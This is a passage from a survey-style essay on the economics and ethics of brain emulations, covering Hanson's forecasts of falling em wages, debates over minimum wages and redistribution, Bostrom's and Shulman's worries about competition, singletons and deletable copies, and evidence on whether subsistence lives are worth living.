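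In this scenario, pay falls even as the economy grows, because the number of workers is growing so fast. Hanson argues in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) that factories can now make machines far faster than families can raise skilled workers, and each further machine adds less when there is nobody new to run it. If factories could also make the workers, labour and capital would grow together, and he thinks the economy might double every month or even faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

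In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson builds a more cautious model, starting from a standard formula for output:

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. L is labour, whether human or machine, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, such as factories, roads and training. The exponents determine how much each input affects output, and Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. An extra unit of labour earns what it adds to output, which is αY/L.

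Applying the invented twentyfold pay cut to this formula gives a rough idea of the gain. If only the amount of labour changes, employers hire about 54 times as much and output rises about 2.7 times. Payments to capital rise by the same factor, because many more workers use the same buildings and machines. If investors then add capital until its return falls back to its original level, labour reaches 400 times its old level and output 20 times. This matches the bottom row of the table, but for the whole economy.

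In his own calculation of growth over time, Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years. Investors can buy ordinary computers or machine workers and choose whichever pays better, so both must offer the same return. This ties wages to the price of computers, so wages also halve every two years. Economic growth rises from 4.3 per cent a year to 45 per cent, and the economy doubles in about 18 months instead of 16 years. Pay per worker can fall by almost 30 per cent a year in this booming economy because the machine workforce more than doubles every year. These numbers depend on the exponents and on the steady fall in computer prices, and Hanson presents them as an illustration.

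An em whose pay halves isn't necessarily worse off, because the hardware she runs on is getting cheaper too. A biological human with the same job still has to buy food, so falling wages would stop supporting human workers well before they stopped supporting ems.

### Who would own the growth

Hanson thinks humans could stop working and still get richer by living on investments. In *What the Future Holds* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan sums up the view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon argued that larger populations bring prosperity, and Thomas Malthus argued that they push wages down to subsistence.

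In 1994 Hanson claimed only that it is possible to make almost everyone better off. For most people to gain, there must be peace, they must own a broad mix of assets that includes shares in the firms that lend to ems, and a large enough part of em wages must go to repaying those loans.

Hanson's IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* gives wages as roughly two-thirds of income in rich countries. At that share, a household with an income of 60,000 gets 40,000 from wages and 20,000 from investments. If wages fall to a twentieth of their previous level, the household loses 38,000 and needs its investment income to rise to 58,000 to make up the loss. If investment income grows as fast as the economy, this will take a little over two years when the economy doubles every 18 months, and under seven weeks when it doubles every month.

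Few households own that much. According to the World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* of its 2026 report, the richest tenth of the world's people own three-quarters of its wealth and the poorer half own 2 per cent. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts the holdings of a person in the poorer half at about €6,500. Suppose such a person loses all wages, spends €5,000 a year, and keeps all their savings in investments that grow with the economy. If the economy doubles every month, the savings grow by far more than the person spends, but if it doubles every 18 months, they run out in about two years. So for the poorest owners, a comfortable retirement depends on the more extreme growth forecast, and people with no savings gain nothing at either rate.

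Hanson saw the problem and suggested that people swap part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds before the transition. That could help, but investors who shared his forecast would pay very little for a claim on wages they expected to vanish. He also suggested taxing ems and copies and giving the proceeds to those who would otherwise lose. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that humans would "collectively" be rich, referring to their total wealth, but he told io9 that humans without assets may or may not receive charity.

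Loans seem easier to secure. Hanson proposes that lenders refuse credit to every copy in a clan if any one of them has deliberately defaulted, or that they lend to the clan as a whole. Either arrangement needs legal support. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he says the bargain might make ems slaves of their owners, free minds who rent their hardware and face "eviction" if they can't pay, or free minds in debt who face "repossession". He says his economic conclusions hardly depend on which of these is more common. That may be right about wages and investment returns, but the difference would matter a great deal to the ems.

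Hanson's later work weakens his 1994 case for peace between humans and ems. He argued then that groups who live and trade together rarely go to war, just as short people don't murder tall people in their sleep. Because violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture, he wanted ems to be integrated with humans as fully as possible. But *Brain Emulation Economies* predicts that most ems will live in a few huge, dense cities, and the IEEE Spectrum article predicts that rents there will exclude most humans. If both predictions are right, the market would produce the separation he warned against.

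In his 2012 talk, Hanson compared humans to today's retirees, who produce little and own a lot. Nobody kills retirees for their money, because doing so would threaten institutions that everyone else relies on. Ems with savings would also have reason to protect property in general. The comparison is weaker in that workers today expect to retire, while no em expects to become a biological human.

### Whether a law could keep wages up

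The bioethicist James Hughes thought Hanson had given politics far too small a role. In a 2004 book he called the scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia", and the email debate that followed became Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hughes wanted minimum wages, limits on working hours, a basic income, controls on copying and a slower transition. Hanson answered that he had been forecasting, not recommending, and that economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case because it is the simplest to analyse. He had argued in 1994 that delay would backfire because computers would keep improving in the meantime, giving the first ems a bigger lead over everyone else.

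Hanson's main objection to a high minimum wage was that employers would evade it. If hardware costs $1 a year per em and the law sets pay at $100, an em who needs 10,000 workers would pay $1 million a year to hire them legally. He could instead make 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 a year, plus the cost of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. Hanson concluded that inspectors would have to check every computer in the world capable of running an em, and he found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages more than tenfold. Hughes accepted that this would take global governance, but replied that governments don't abandon labour law because some employers break it, and that new technology could make enforcement cheaper.

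Even a perfectly enforced minimum wage would prevent many minds from being created, which human labour law mostly doesn't do. In the lawyer example with an elasticity of 2, a legal minimum of 50,000 leaves work for 4 times the original number of lawyers instead of 400 times, so for every lawyer who gets the higher wage, 99 never exist. Hughes saw no victims in this because he held that people who don't exist have no rights. Hanson leaned towards thinking that creating a life worth living is good, and that preventing vast numbers of such lives counts against the policy, though not decisively.

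### Poorer copies, by their own choice

Hanson and Hughes also disagreed about who would count as poor. With an elasticity of 2, if a single clan took all the work, its copies would together earn 2 million for every 100,000 that lawyers earned before. The clan would be rich, even though each copy would be among the poorest people alive. Hughes said he would redistribute from rich to poor however they were counted, but admitted that deciding whether to treat a clan as one very rich individual or many very poor ones was a serious problem. Hanson leaned towards treating copies separately, in which case a tax on copies to compensate humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, as he had noted in 1994.

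Hanson wrote that a fall in wealth per copy "would not be a bad thing from their point of view", because by choosing to be copied, they would show that they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one. He compared them to parents who give up money and leisure to have children.

This measures the outcome by the ems' own choices, which is the only reason a fall in pay from 100,000 to 5,000 doesn't count as a loss. Someone who judged the outcome by average income would call it a disaster. So might someone who thought a good life needs time for friends and unpaid projects, even if the ems had signed up willingly.

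The choices also show less than Hanson claims. If our lawyer refuses to be copied, a competitor will agree, and pay will fall to 5,000 anyway. She can't keep earning 100,000 a year by remaining the only copy of herself. By agreeing, she shows only that she prefers having poor copies to having none when pay will collapse either way. She might still have voted to stop all copying. Parents deciding whether to have a third child don't usually expect to lose their salary whatever they decide.

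Selection weakens the evidence further. Lawyers who would have refused to live on 5,000 leave no copies, so nearly all working ems would say in a survey that they approve of the change, whether or not it had been good for lawyers as a whole. A defender of Hanson can fairly answer that the existing copies are the ones living these lives, and outsiders should be slow to overrule them. On the total view, their approval could justify the whole arrangement, provided wanting to go on living is good evidence that a life is worth living.

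## 2004 to 2014: Bostrom's argument that competition could remove what makes life valuable

Hanson's ems give up inessentials but remain recognisable people. They have feelings, take a day off when the rest makes up for the lost work, and would tell a pollster they are glad to exist. Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if selection kept removing whatever was not needed. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two futures in which the economy keeps growing richer and more complex while everything people value about being alive disappears.

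Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He wants to undermine the comfortable view that evolution will keep improving things because it has so far. People would see an encouraging record even if the odds had been terrible. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, anyone able to wonder about it would live on one of the others.

### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

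In the first future, researchers learn to separate an em's brain into modules, such as those that handle arithmetic or language, and to connect them to modules from other ems. Modules that meet a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which spreads the standard. Ems then start to rent modules instead of using their own. An em might first rent arithmetic by the minute, then a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an "executive" module that reads her goals and manages her life for her. An em who prefers to think for himself is like someone who knits his own cardigans. He does nothing wrong, but he gets less done, and over time the renters take his share of the work. Eventually the economy may consist of modules trading with one another, with no conscious being among them.

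This could happen only if a mind organized like a human's is not the most efficient combination of abilities. Bostrom admits that it may be the most efficient, since an arithmetic module may work well only with a language module that fits it. But brains can't copy their parts at will or send dense signals directly to other brains, and minds without those limits may work best when organized very differently. He compares the result to a corporation. A corporation is complicated, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything beyond what its staff feel, and people close one down without remorse if it serves nobody. He calls a world of such things with no staff "uninhabited".

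In the second future, the workers stay conscious. People value humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and parenting for their own sake, and a taste for them helped our ancestors reproduce. But the most successful workers may be those who do only drab, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

The two futures are bad in different ways. In the first, nobody is conscious, so there is no welfare on any theory that requires feeling. The second is plainly a loss on an objective list theory, but a hedonist's verdict would depend on whether the drudges enjoy their lives. Bostrom took up that question ten years later.

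### Why human tastes might not last

Bostrom argues that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that people still have tastes that suited earlier conditions. Most people want sex, love and a family of manageable size, and these desires no longer produce as many children as people could support. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his spare time donating to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does this. Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stood still, evolution would probably remove the mismatch, perhaps by giving people a direct desire for descendants or a strong dislike of contraception.

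Among humans that would take many generations, but a population of freely copying ems might double in days and close the gap almost at once. Wages would then fall as Hanson described. A government that guaranteed every em an income while allowing unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt, however fast the economy grew. Expanding into space wouldn't help for long, because a freely copying population grows exponentially, while the resources within reach would grow only as a power of time even if ems spread at the speed of light.

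To see how much speed matters, suppose clans that make time for art and friends grow 10% more slowly than clans that don't, and that both groups start with equal numbers. If the busier clans double every 15 years, they outnumber the others by two to one after 150 years. If they double every month, they reach that ratio in ten months, and after ten years they outnumber the others by about 4,000 to one.

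In this example, the leisured clans also become vastly more numerous, and only their share declines. Bostrom distinguishes this from the usual evolutionary defeat, in which the losers run out of resources and die. He doubts that the leisured clans could keep their property forever, but he thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if they did, because their rivals would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. That judgement relies on something like the total view. Someone who cares only about how existing people fare might not consider a small, secure population of contented ems a disaster.

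### Whether play would pay its way

Perhaps art and play would survive because they impress others. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because a sickly bird couldn't bear the burden, so a peahen who chooses a splendid tail is likely to get a healthy mate. Biologists call this costly signalling. Jokes, poems and dancing may work in a similar way, as evidence of a quick mind or a fit body. Ems might also need to prove qualities that others can't easily see.

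Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Much display in nature exists to attract mates, which ems don't need because they can reproduce by copying themselves. Ems may also have more efficient ways to prove themselves. A bank considering a loan asks for statements and ignores the customer's Rolex, and in future an auditor might inspect an em's mind directly. Finally, the displays that survive may not be worth having. Chiefs among the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth, and young men elsewhere show their courage in gang fights.

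The point about auditors is especially strong for ems. An employer who doubts an em's wit or stamina can start a copy from her saved file and test it, so she doesn't need to demonstrate those qualities through art such as poetry.

Hanson thinks that play is useful in other ways. *Play Will Persist* points out that birds, turtles, fish and even some invertebrates play, although nearly all animals live close to subsistence. Young animals use an estimated 2 to 15 per cent of their daily calories on play, and it can get them killed. One biologist watched sea lions attack 102 seal pups and kill 26, of which 22 had been playing in shallow pools just beforehand. Hanson infers that play must bring large benefits to be so widespread despite the energy it takes and the danger. It lets animals practise skills and discover new ones, and it lets people build trust, settle who ranks above whom, and hint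 at things they would rather not say outright. Ems would need all of this too, so he expects early ems to play nearly as much as people always have. He offers little assurance about the indefinite future, because he thinks nobody can offer much about anything that far ahead.

One reader replied that animals and foragers have free time because more hunting would only tire them out and deplete their prey. An em, by contrast, could always earn more by working another hour. Copying also weakens Hanson's case, at least for play that teaches skills. A clan might need only one member to learn a trade through play, since every later copy would start with the skill. Building trust between strangers and searching for new ideas look like safer reasons for play, because a saved file can't supply either once and for all.

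Other writers have made the hopeful case more broadly. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025), argues that human values are far from arbitrary because Malthusian competition produced them. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), expects reproductive competition to persist among superintelligent beings but notes that evolution often rewards cooperation. He suggests that it might favour loyalty and companionship, and that mates might prefer partners with artistic taste or a kind nature. He adds that rivals would at least give everyone something difficult to strive for.

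This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that competition and kindness never go together, but it is weaker as a forecast. Traits that competition produced can disappear when conditions change, as when some fish moved into caves and lost their eyes. On Wolf's account, difficulty also isn't enough to make a life meaningful, because the life needs a worthwhile object too. An em who struggles all her life over an eighth decimal place may have a pointless task even though it is hard.

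### Would hard-working ems be happy?

In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers how ems doing drudge work would feel. He warns readers against judging this by imagining themselves in an em's place. He also gives little weight to surveys of living people, although their results are fairly positive. People rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and when researchers ask how often they have felt good or bad lately, the average balance is about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. Ems would differ because their moods could be adjusted with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In an unregulated economy, investors seeking the highest return would make those adjustments, so how ems felt would depend on which moods made them most productive.

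Competition might favor unhappy workers. People may be cheerful partly because cheerfulness signals good health and good friends, in which case they are happier than their work requires. Happy workers may also be more prone to daydreaming, and a sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes might suit most jobs better. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine running up a steep treadmill, gasping for breath, with no break until death, more than 49 years away.

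Life for ems could also be happy. They needn't fall ill or get hurt, and they could work in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon, because virtual scenery costs little. If joyful eagerness were the most productive state for most jobs, the em economy could be "quite paradisiacal".

Readers argued about the palaces in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter. One objected that ems who cared about beautiful surroundings would lose out to ems who didn't and focused entirely on their work. Hanson replied that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting.

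Bostrom claims only that nobody knows which mood competition would favor. If happy and unhappy ems do equally good work, an owner loses nothing by choosing happy ones, and a little kindness or a cheap law would be enough to protect happiness. The danger comes from jobs that unhappy ems do better, where even a small advantage could be decisive. Suppose an anxious accountant matches 101 invoices in the time a cheerful one takes to match 100. An employer today might not notice the difference, but if pay only just covers the cost of hardware, the anxious clan can charge a price at which the cheerful clan can't afford to run.

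Bostrom suggests two safeguards. Somebody should be able to step in if things go badly, and ems should have an "escape hatch" into death in case life becomes permanently worse than nothing. The second would spare individuals but might do little to improve the economy. An em who chooses death stops earning, so owners would keep copying those who tolerated the same conditions.

### Whether feeling does any work

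In the same chapter, Bostrom describes the first scenario with its best-known image, "a Disneyland with no children", meaning a society of economic miracles with nobody there to benefit. He also gives a second way this could happen. Pleasure and pain motivate animals, but they may be a clumsy way to motivate an artificial agent, which could instead act on an explicit ranking of outcomes. Engineers might build such agents from scratch, or ems might edit themselves until little of the original brain remained.

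Buyers pay for output, not for experience as such, so experience will last only if it helps produce the output or accompanies something that does. Whether either is true depends on what consciousness is.

If Chalmers is right that experience goes with organisation, an em will still feel as long as its program works like a brain, however fierce the competition. But competition could change the organisation, and Chalmers's argument about swapping neurons doesn't show that experience would survive such changes. Each of his electronic parts does exactly what its neuron did, whereas an em rents a module because it does something better than the em's own brain could. If Tononi and Koch are right, ems on conventional computers have no experience of their own from the start, so a society of them would be Bostrom's "Disneyland without children" even without competition.

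Bostrom's pessimism about consciousness is justified only if some unfeeling design can do the same work, and do it more cheaply. Both may be true, but no one has shown either. The possibility is alarming because the loss would be hard to detect. Anyone could see that ems had stopped dancing, but an em who had edited away her capacity to feel might still describe her feelings fluently if customers liked to hear about them.

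### New minds inside the economy

Also in 2014, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepted the bleak premise and looked for hope in what might follow from it. He supposed competition so tight that any agent failing to take its most profitable action would be eliminated, perhaps within a millionth of a second. The agents might formally have choices, but never a real alternative. To an outsider, a region of space full of them would look more like a place with strange laws of physics than like a market.

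Alexander then drew on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules about their neighbours. The cells have no purpose, yet they form patterns that travel and even copy themselves. Trade among mindless agents might also produce patterns that reproduce, and these might evolve over a very long time into thinking beings, who would study the economy they were made of as we study matter. Competition among the agents wouldn't remove these beings, because each agent inside a pattern would already be taking its most profitable action.

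He called this a very faint hope and labelled the later part of his essay crackpottery. One reader asked why larger minds should escape the pressures that had ruined the small ones, and Alexander imagined the new beings building their own economy and falling into the same trap. Nothing in the story suggests that their lives would be good. The story does expose a gap in the Disneyland image, because a society made entirely of unfeeling agents could still contain feeling beings at some other scale, though this would not help the ems whom the economy had displaced.

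### Working first and living later

A simpler way to avoid this loss would be to compete now and enjoy the proceeds later. Joe Carlsmith examines this idea in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), using what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls the "strategy-stealing assumption". Under this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can copy their rivals' strategies while they gather resources and then spend those resources on better things. For example, a clan of ems that loved music could work without a break for a century and then retire to enjoy concerts.

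Carlsmith also separates labour from the values that direct it. Ems who enjoy life could own a workforce of unfeeling machines and live on its earnings instead of working themselves. Bostrom had allowed for this in 2004, when he wrote that unfeeling agents might be useful to feeling ones. If ems lived this way, selection for the best workers would do little to determine who spends the money.

The assumption can fail, though. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They would burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, while anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would preserve it. An enforceable agreement could help everyone in an ordinary arms race because they would all prefer to slow down, but locusts would not. Decent agents may also refuse strategies that would help them compete but involve suffering, and they may have to use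 resources to keep their own values from drifting. Ems could need a lot of resources for this. After a hundred years without music, the clan might find that its interest in concerts had been moved to the archive Moravec describes.

### A power without rivals

If the default course leads to a dreadful outcome, Bostrom sees two possible ways to change it. The first is to stop joyless or unfeeling competitors from appearing. Error-checking could make copies exact, but ems would still change by learning, upgrading themselves and combining modules. Some people alive today would also happily give up all leisure to have more copies, and he can think of no ethical way to keep them out of the population. A society rigid enough to prevent every such change would be undesirable too.

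He prefers the other approach, which is to change economic incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise whole, feeling minds. If a bundle of rented modules matched 125 invoices on the hardware a whole em needs to match 100, a tax of a fifth of the bundle's earnings would leave the two earning the same. Firms would still use modules for jobs where their advantage was larger, and Bostrom accepts that. He wants feeling minds to keep enough room to thrive, and he doesn't object to unfeeling minds that leave them that room.

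People who value such minds could in principle pay for them without any tax, but Bostrom doubts they would pay enough. Their values might change over the ages, and more productive rivals might rob them or lobby for laws that amount to robbery. Even if a million people all wanted minds that feel to exist in the distant future, each might spend nothing on it, knowing that one contribution would make no difference.

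One country couldn't solve the problem alone. With the tax, it would get less from its computers than a neighbour that had no such tax, and it would either fall behind or foresee this and drop the policy. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one highest decision-making power, could control evolution. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, an alliance, or even a shared moral code that people reliably enforced.

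A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed a looser arrangement in which each clan would count as one citizen and receive one basic income, however many copies it contained. A clan that made more copies would have to divide the same income among them, so the scheme would avoid the bankruptcy that Bostrom predicted. Another reader answered that clans which chose to make many busy, poor copies would still make up most of the population, and that weaker clans would need someone powerful enough to protect their shares, which would again mean a singleton.

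Bostrom warns that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Today a tyranny may lose a war, fall behind its neighbours or face a revolt. A singleton would have no neighbours, and to function it would have to prevent any internal challenge to its constitution. That security would let it protect music and friendship even if doing so reduced output, but it would protect bad rulers equally well. Bostrom leaves open whether anyone should try to create a singleton.

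### Copies who accept deletion

Shulman's 2010 paper on groups of self-sacrificing copies is relevant to both dangers. Shulman thinks replacing tired workers with fresh copies could raise output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. A group might gain even more by testing different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keeping the best and deleting the rest.

Most people would object to being one of the rest. But some regard the deletion of a recent copy as no worse than forgetting a night out, and others would die for a cause, as soldiers do. Selection would favour ems with either attitude. Even a selfish em about to split in two would have a reason to encourage such attitudes, because if she cares equally about both successors, she will want them to care about each other.

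War would add to the pressure. Shulman imagines a country that can destroy its enemy by striking first but will lose 90 per cent of its inhabitants in the retaliation. Ordinary people would find that loss unbearable, but a clan that deletes copies every day could treat it as a temporary shortage of hardware.

The same attitude could make a singleton easier to build. Police officers could be repeatedly started from one well-tested file and deleted before their opinions had time to change. They would stay loyal indefinitely, and there could be one for every other resident. Rival states could send joint teams to inspect each other's computers, then restore the inspectors to an earlier save so that they took no secrets home. These methods would make it possible to enforce treaties limiting competition among ems, but also to enforce what Shulman calls "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".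 He concludes that ems lower the risk of endless competition and raise the risk of a singleton with terrible values, and he recommends choosing and testing the first ems with great care.

Hanson, replying on Overcoming Bias, doubted that shared values would hold a whole world together, since nations achieve much less loyalty than teams and firms do. Copies in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge that learning into one mind, so a clan that keeps resetting its copies to a single file loses much of its ability to innovate. If he is right, the police force would be loyal but slow to adapt, and a singleton would be harder to build than Shulman thought. The officers would also have little of what Bostrom wanted a singleton to protect, because a copy that lasts for one shift has no time to make a friend or take up a hobby.

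## 2009 to 2015: Is a life at subsistence worth living?

Bostrom worried about what competition might eventually do to minds. Many of Hanson's readers were more immediately worried about the subsistence wages that nearly all ems would earn in the economy he forecast. They assumed that such lives would be wretched, even if ems stayed recognisably human.

In his 2009 essay *This Is the Dreamtime*, Hanson describes the present as a brief exception, an argument he revisits in *Dreamtime Drift*. Our distant ancestors lived closer to subsistence than we do, and he expects our distant descendants to do the same. Anyone who thinks a life near subsistence can't be worth living therefore has to say the same about the lives of most people who have ever lived.

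### Poor without being hungry

Hanson told the *Superintelligence* reading group that ems would be poor only in the sense that they would have to work many hours to survive. According to *Superintelligence 18*, he expected ems to feel no hunger, cold, pain or sickness unless they wanted to. He also denied that earning a low wage is like being a slave. Most people in history were poor, and a typical poor person did not live as a slave did.

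One reader replied that, to survive, poor people and slaves both have to do work they hate. Hanson answered that most poor people in history were not employees. That is true, but it is not very reassuring about ems. A poor peasant with her own plot could still decide when to weed it, whereas an em on a subsistence wage has to sell nearly all her time to pay for her hardware.

His argument about hunger is stronger. A farm worker who earns too little goes hungry, but an em who earns too little can run more slowly, and she would notice only that the clock on the wall had sped up. In another online discussion of Hanson's scenario, a participant guessed that people's feelings about a shortage of computing time would be less deeply ingrained than those about a shortage of food.

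Another member of the reading group pointed out that removing pain can improve a life only so much. Once an em has no hunger or illness, any further happiness has to come from something else. Hanson has argued that pleasure and pain evolved to motivate our ancestors in a world near subsistence, and that our descendants will likewise adapt to find joy and meaning in such a world. But natural selection gave our ancestors fear and grief as well as joy, and Bostrom's doubt about whether the most productive moods are pleasant applies here too.

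### What poor people say about their lives

Hanson also defended his view in a blog post, *Poor Folks Do Smile*, and some surveys support him. Galbraith and colleagues (2024), in *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, surveyed 2,966 people at 19 sites around the world. At most sites, the estimated money income was less than US$1,000 per person a year. Participants rated their satisfaction with life at 6.8 out of 10 on average, and at four sites the average was above 8.

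Other evidence is less favourable. The Gallup World Poll, which covers many more low-income countries, finds high ratings only in rich ones. The wording may explain part of the difference. Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder whose top rung is the best possible life, which could make them think of richer people. *Happy just because* (2021) reports life satisfaction only slightly above neutral in three Indigenous societies, and warns that such questions may impose Western ideas of happiness on people who don't share them. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* (2020), however, cites earlier fieldwork that found high satisfaction among Inuit, Maasai and Amish people. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) says that some outsiders romanticise poverty but that people who live in it do not.

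These studies make it hard to claim that a low income rules out a good life, but they don't show that ems would have whatever makes some poor people's lives good. A herder with almost no cash may own cattle, work beside her relatives and choose how to spend the afternoon. Ems would also lack money, but they wouldn't necessarily have property, family to work with or control over their time. When the people in *Happy just because* explained their ratings, those in all three societies mentioned health and, to a lesser extent, social life. Ems would have good health without paying for it, but they would have to find time for a social life.

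Studies of income help show which harms of poverty ems would share and which they would escape. *Income and Well-Being* (2016) compared people's own incomes with the average income of their county. People with higher incomes were happier, more satisfied and less prone to negative emotion, while living in a richer county was associated only with less negative emotion. The paper suggests that money protects people from hunger and cold, which hurt whatever their neighbours earn, but makes people happy mainly by putting them ahead of others.

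If that is right, Hanson has a good case. Ems would not suffer hunger or cold, and most of the ems around them would be just as poor. It would also fit the Easterlin paradox. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026) describes this as the observation that US life satisfaction showed no clear upward trend despite substantial economic growth. One proposed explanation is that people compare themselves with others, so they feel no better off when everyone gets richer together. Ems would still have some people to envy, though. Hanson's copied lawyer, for example, remembers the salary, spouse and painting that her original kept.

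The usual relationship between income and happiness is less encouraging. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* (2022) reports that higher income is most strongly associated with happiness among the poorest people, and a fall to subsistence would put ems in that group. The fall might hurt ems less than humans, because poor humans often spend extra money on food or medicine, which ems would not need. But money can also buy security and the freedom to leave a bad job, and ems would want those as much as anyone. Researchers also dispute whether happiness stops rising above about $75,000 a year. *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it* (2023) argues that it keeps rising, as its title indicates, but that dispute concerns higher incomes and has little bearing on ems at subsistence.

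None of these surveys can show where a life stops being worth living. Someone who rates her life at 3 out of 10 may be very glad to have it. A hedonist would also want to know how people feel from hour to hour, but the 6.8 in the study by Galbraith and colleagues is a judgement about life as a whole.

### Mass death among ems who love life

In an online exchange with Hanson, Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a problem that average happiness doesn't show. He objected to a future in which huge numbers of uploads love life but are unhappy and die anyway.

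An em on a subsistence wage has no savings, so if her pay covers her hardware only on average, she will eventually have a month when she can't afford to run. If 1 per cent of a trillion such ems stopped running each month for this reason, that would be ten billion ems a month, more than the number of humans alive today. Copies of luckier ems would take over their hardware. Each em would have about an 89 per cent chance of lasting a year and a 30 per cent chance of lasting ten. Selection would also have filled the population with ems who strongly want to keep running.

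Someone could save these ems instead of deleting them, since storing a file costs far less than running it. That would be a mercy if anyone later had a reason to start them again, but with cheaper or better workers always available, most of the files might never be run again.

Hanson answered that almost any competitive future contains a great deal of death if one defines death broadly enough. He didn't think this meant individuals would often feel terror at the prospect, because that depends on how they think about it. He may be right about fear, but Armstrong could still object that the ems lose futures they wanted, just as people who die without warning, and so without fear, lose theirs.

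Hanson also argued that if hard, precarious lives are not worth living, Armstrong should wish that most of his ancestors had never existed. He suspected that Armstrong really wanted to stop change, so that people like himself would go on running the world. Armstrong replied that he would have preferred his ancestors' lives to be better, rather than more numerous. He wanted plenty of change, toward "more excitement! more freedom! more fun!" He would happily accept a world without mathematicians, men, academics or any copy of himself if that avoided the Malthusian future.

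Another participant pressed Hanson to compare his scenario with life now. Hanson said that nobody gets to choose between the two, but he compared them anyway. He forecast that the human population would exist either way and that trillions of ems would join it, whose lives would be worth living and about as good as the humans' lives. "That sounds good to me," he wrote.

Few people would object to the prospect as he describes it. People disagree about whether his description is accurate, and about how much the number of ems should count if their lives turn out to be much worse than ours.

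### Wanting to go on and living well

Hanson's best evidence that em lives would be good is that ems would want them. He predicted in 1994 that most uploads would value life "even when life is hard or short". In a passage reproduced in the guide for *Superintelligence 18*, he compares people who reject the em future to parents thinking of disowning a child. He advises them to first see the new era as its residents do, and to learn what those residents enjoy and take pride in.

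But people often want things that don't make them happy, as Hanson himself has pointed out. In a post that Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, he says that wanting and happiness are different feelings. His examples include people who expect that they would choose money over sleep, or a useful internship over an interesting one, even though they think the choice would make them less happy.

Neuroscientists have found a similar split in animals. Rats lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, so researchers can judge whether a rat likes its food separately from whether it seeks food out. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson's *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016) describes rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to one another. These rats will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick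 their lips at sugar. Berridge and Robinson think that in addiction, drugs increase a person's craving while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

In *Hyperdopaminergic Mutant Mice Have Higher "Wanting" But Not "Liking" for Sweet Rewards* (2003), Susana Peciña and colleagues tested mice with unusually high dopamine. The mice learned to run to a sweet reward more quickly than ordinary mice and were harder to distract on the way, but showed no sign of enjoying the reward more. Employers would want to copy ems with these traits. If they select for eagerness, they could end up with ems who badly want the next task but get little pleasure from finishing it.

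People also have reasons to stay alive that don't depend on having a good life. During Armstrong's exchange with Hanson, a middle-aged translator of dull technical texts said they were unsure whether their life so far had contained more good than bad. The translator would have seen no reason to create another person to live the same life, but wanted to carry on, partly because of a husband, a cat and a coming holiday, and partly because dying would probably be unpleasant. A copy would not have to relive the translator's past, but it would start with the attachments and the fear of dying that make it hard to stop living.

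So an em's wish to go on is some evidence that her life is good, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Let G mean that her life is good, B that it is bad, and W that she wants to continue. Then

P(G | W) = P(W | G) · P(G) ÷ [P(W | G) · P(G) + P(W | B) · P(B)]

In an example with invented numbers, there is an even chance that her life is good, and 95 per cent of people with good lives want to go on, as do 40 per cent of people with bad lives. Learning that she wants to go on then raises the probability that her life is good to 0.475 ÷ 0.675, or about 70 per cent.

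If employers and lenders then spend some years copying only ems who love life, perhaps 99 per cent of ems with good lives and 95 per cent of those with bad lives will want to continue. The same answer from the em now gives a probability of 0.495 ÷ 0.970, or about 51 per cent, that her life is good. An observer learns almost nothing from her enthusiasm, because she would very probably be enthusiastic whether her life was good or bad.

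This doesn't show that her life is bad. But even a survey of a trillion ems would barely change the views of optimists or pessimists. Someone who was 80 per cent confident that em lives are good would end up at 81 per cent, and someone who started at 20 per cent would end up at 21.

One participant in the online discussions suggested looking at whether ems want more copies of themselves, or want to run faster. A wish for copies seems a poor test, because selection favours that trait most directly. It would be better to ask unselected ems. Researchers could scan people at random, run them for a year on a subsistence wage, and see how many wanted to continue.

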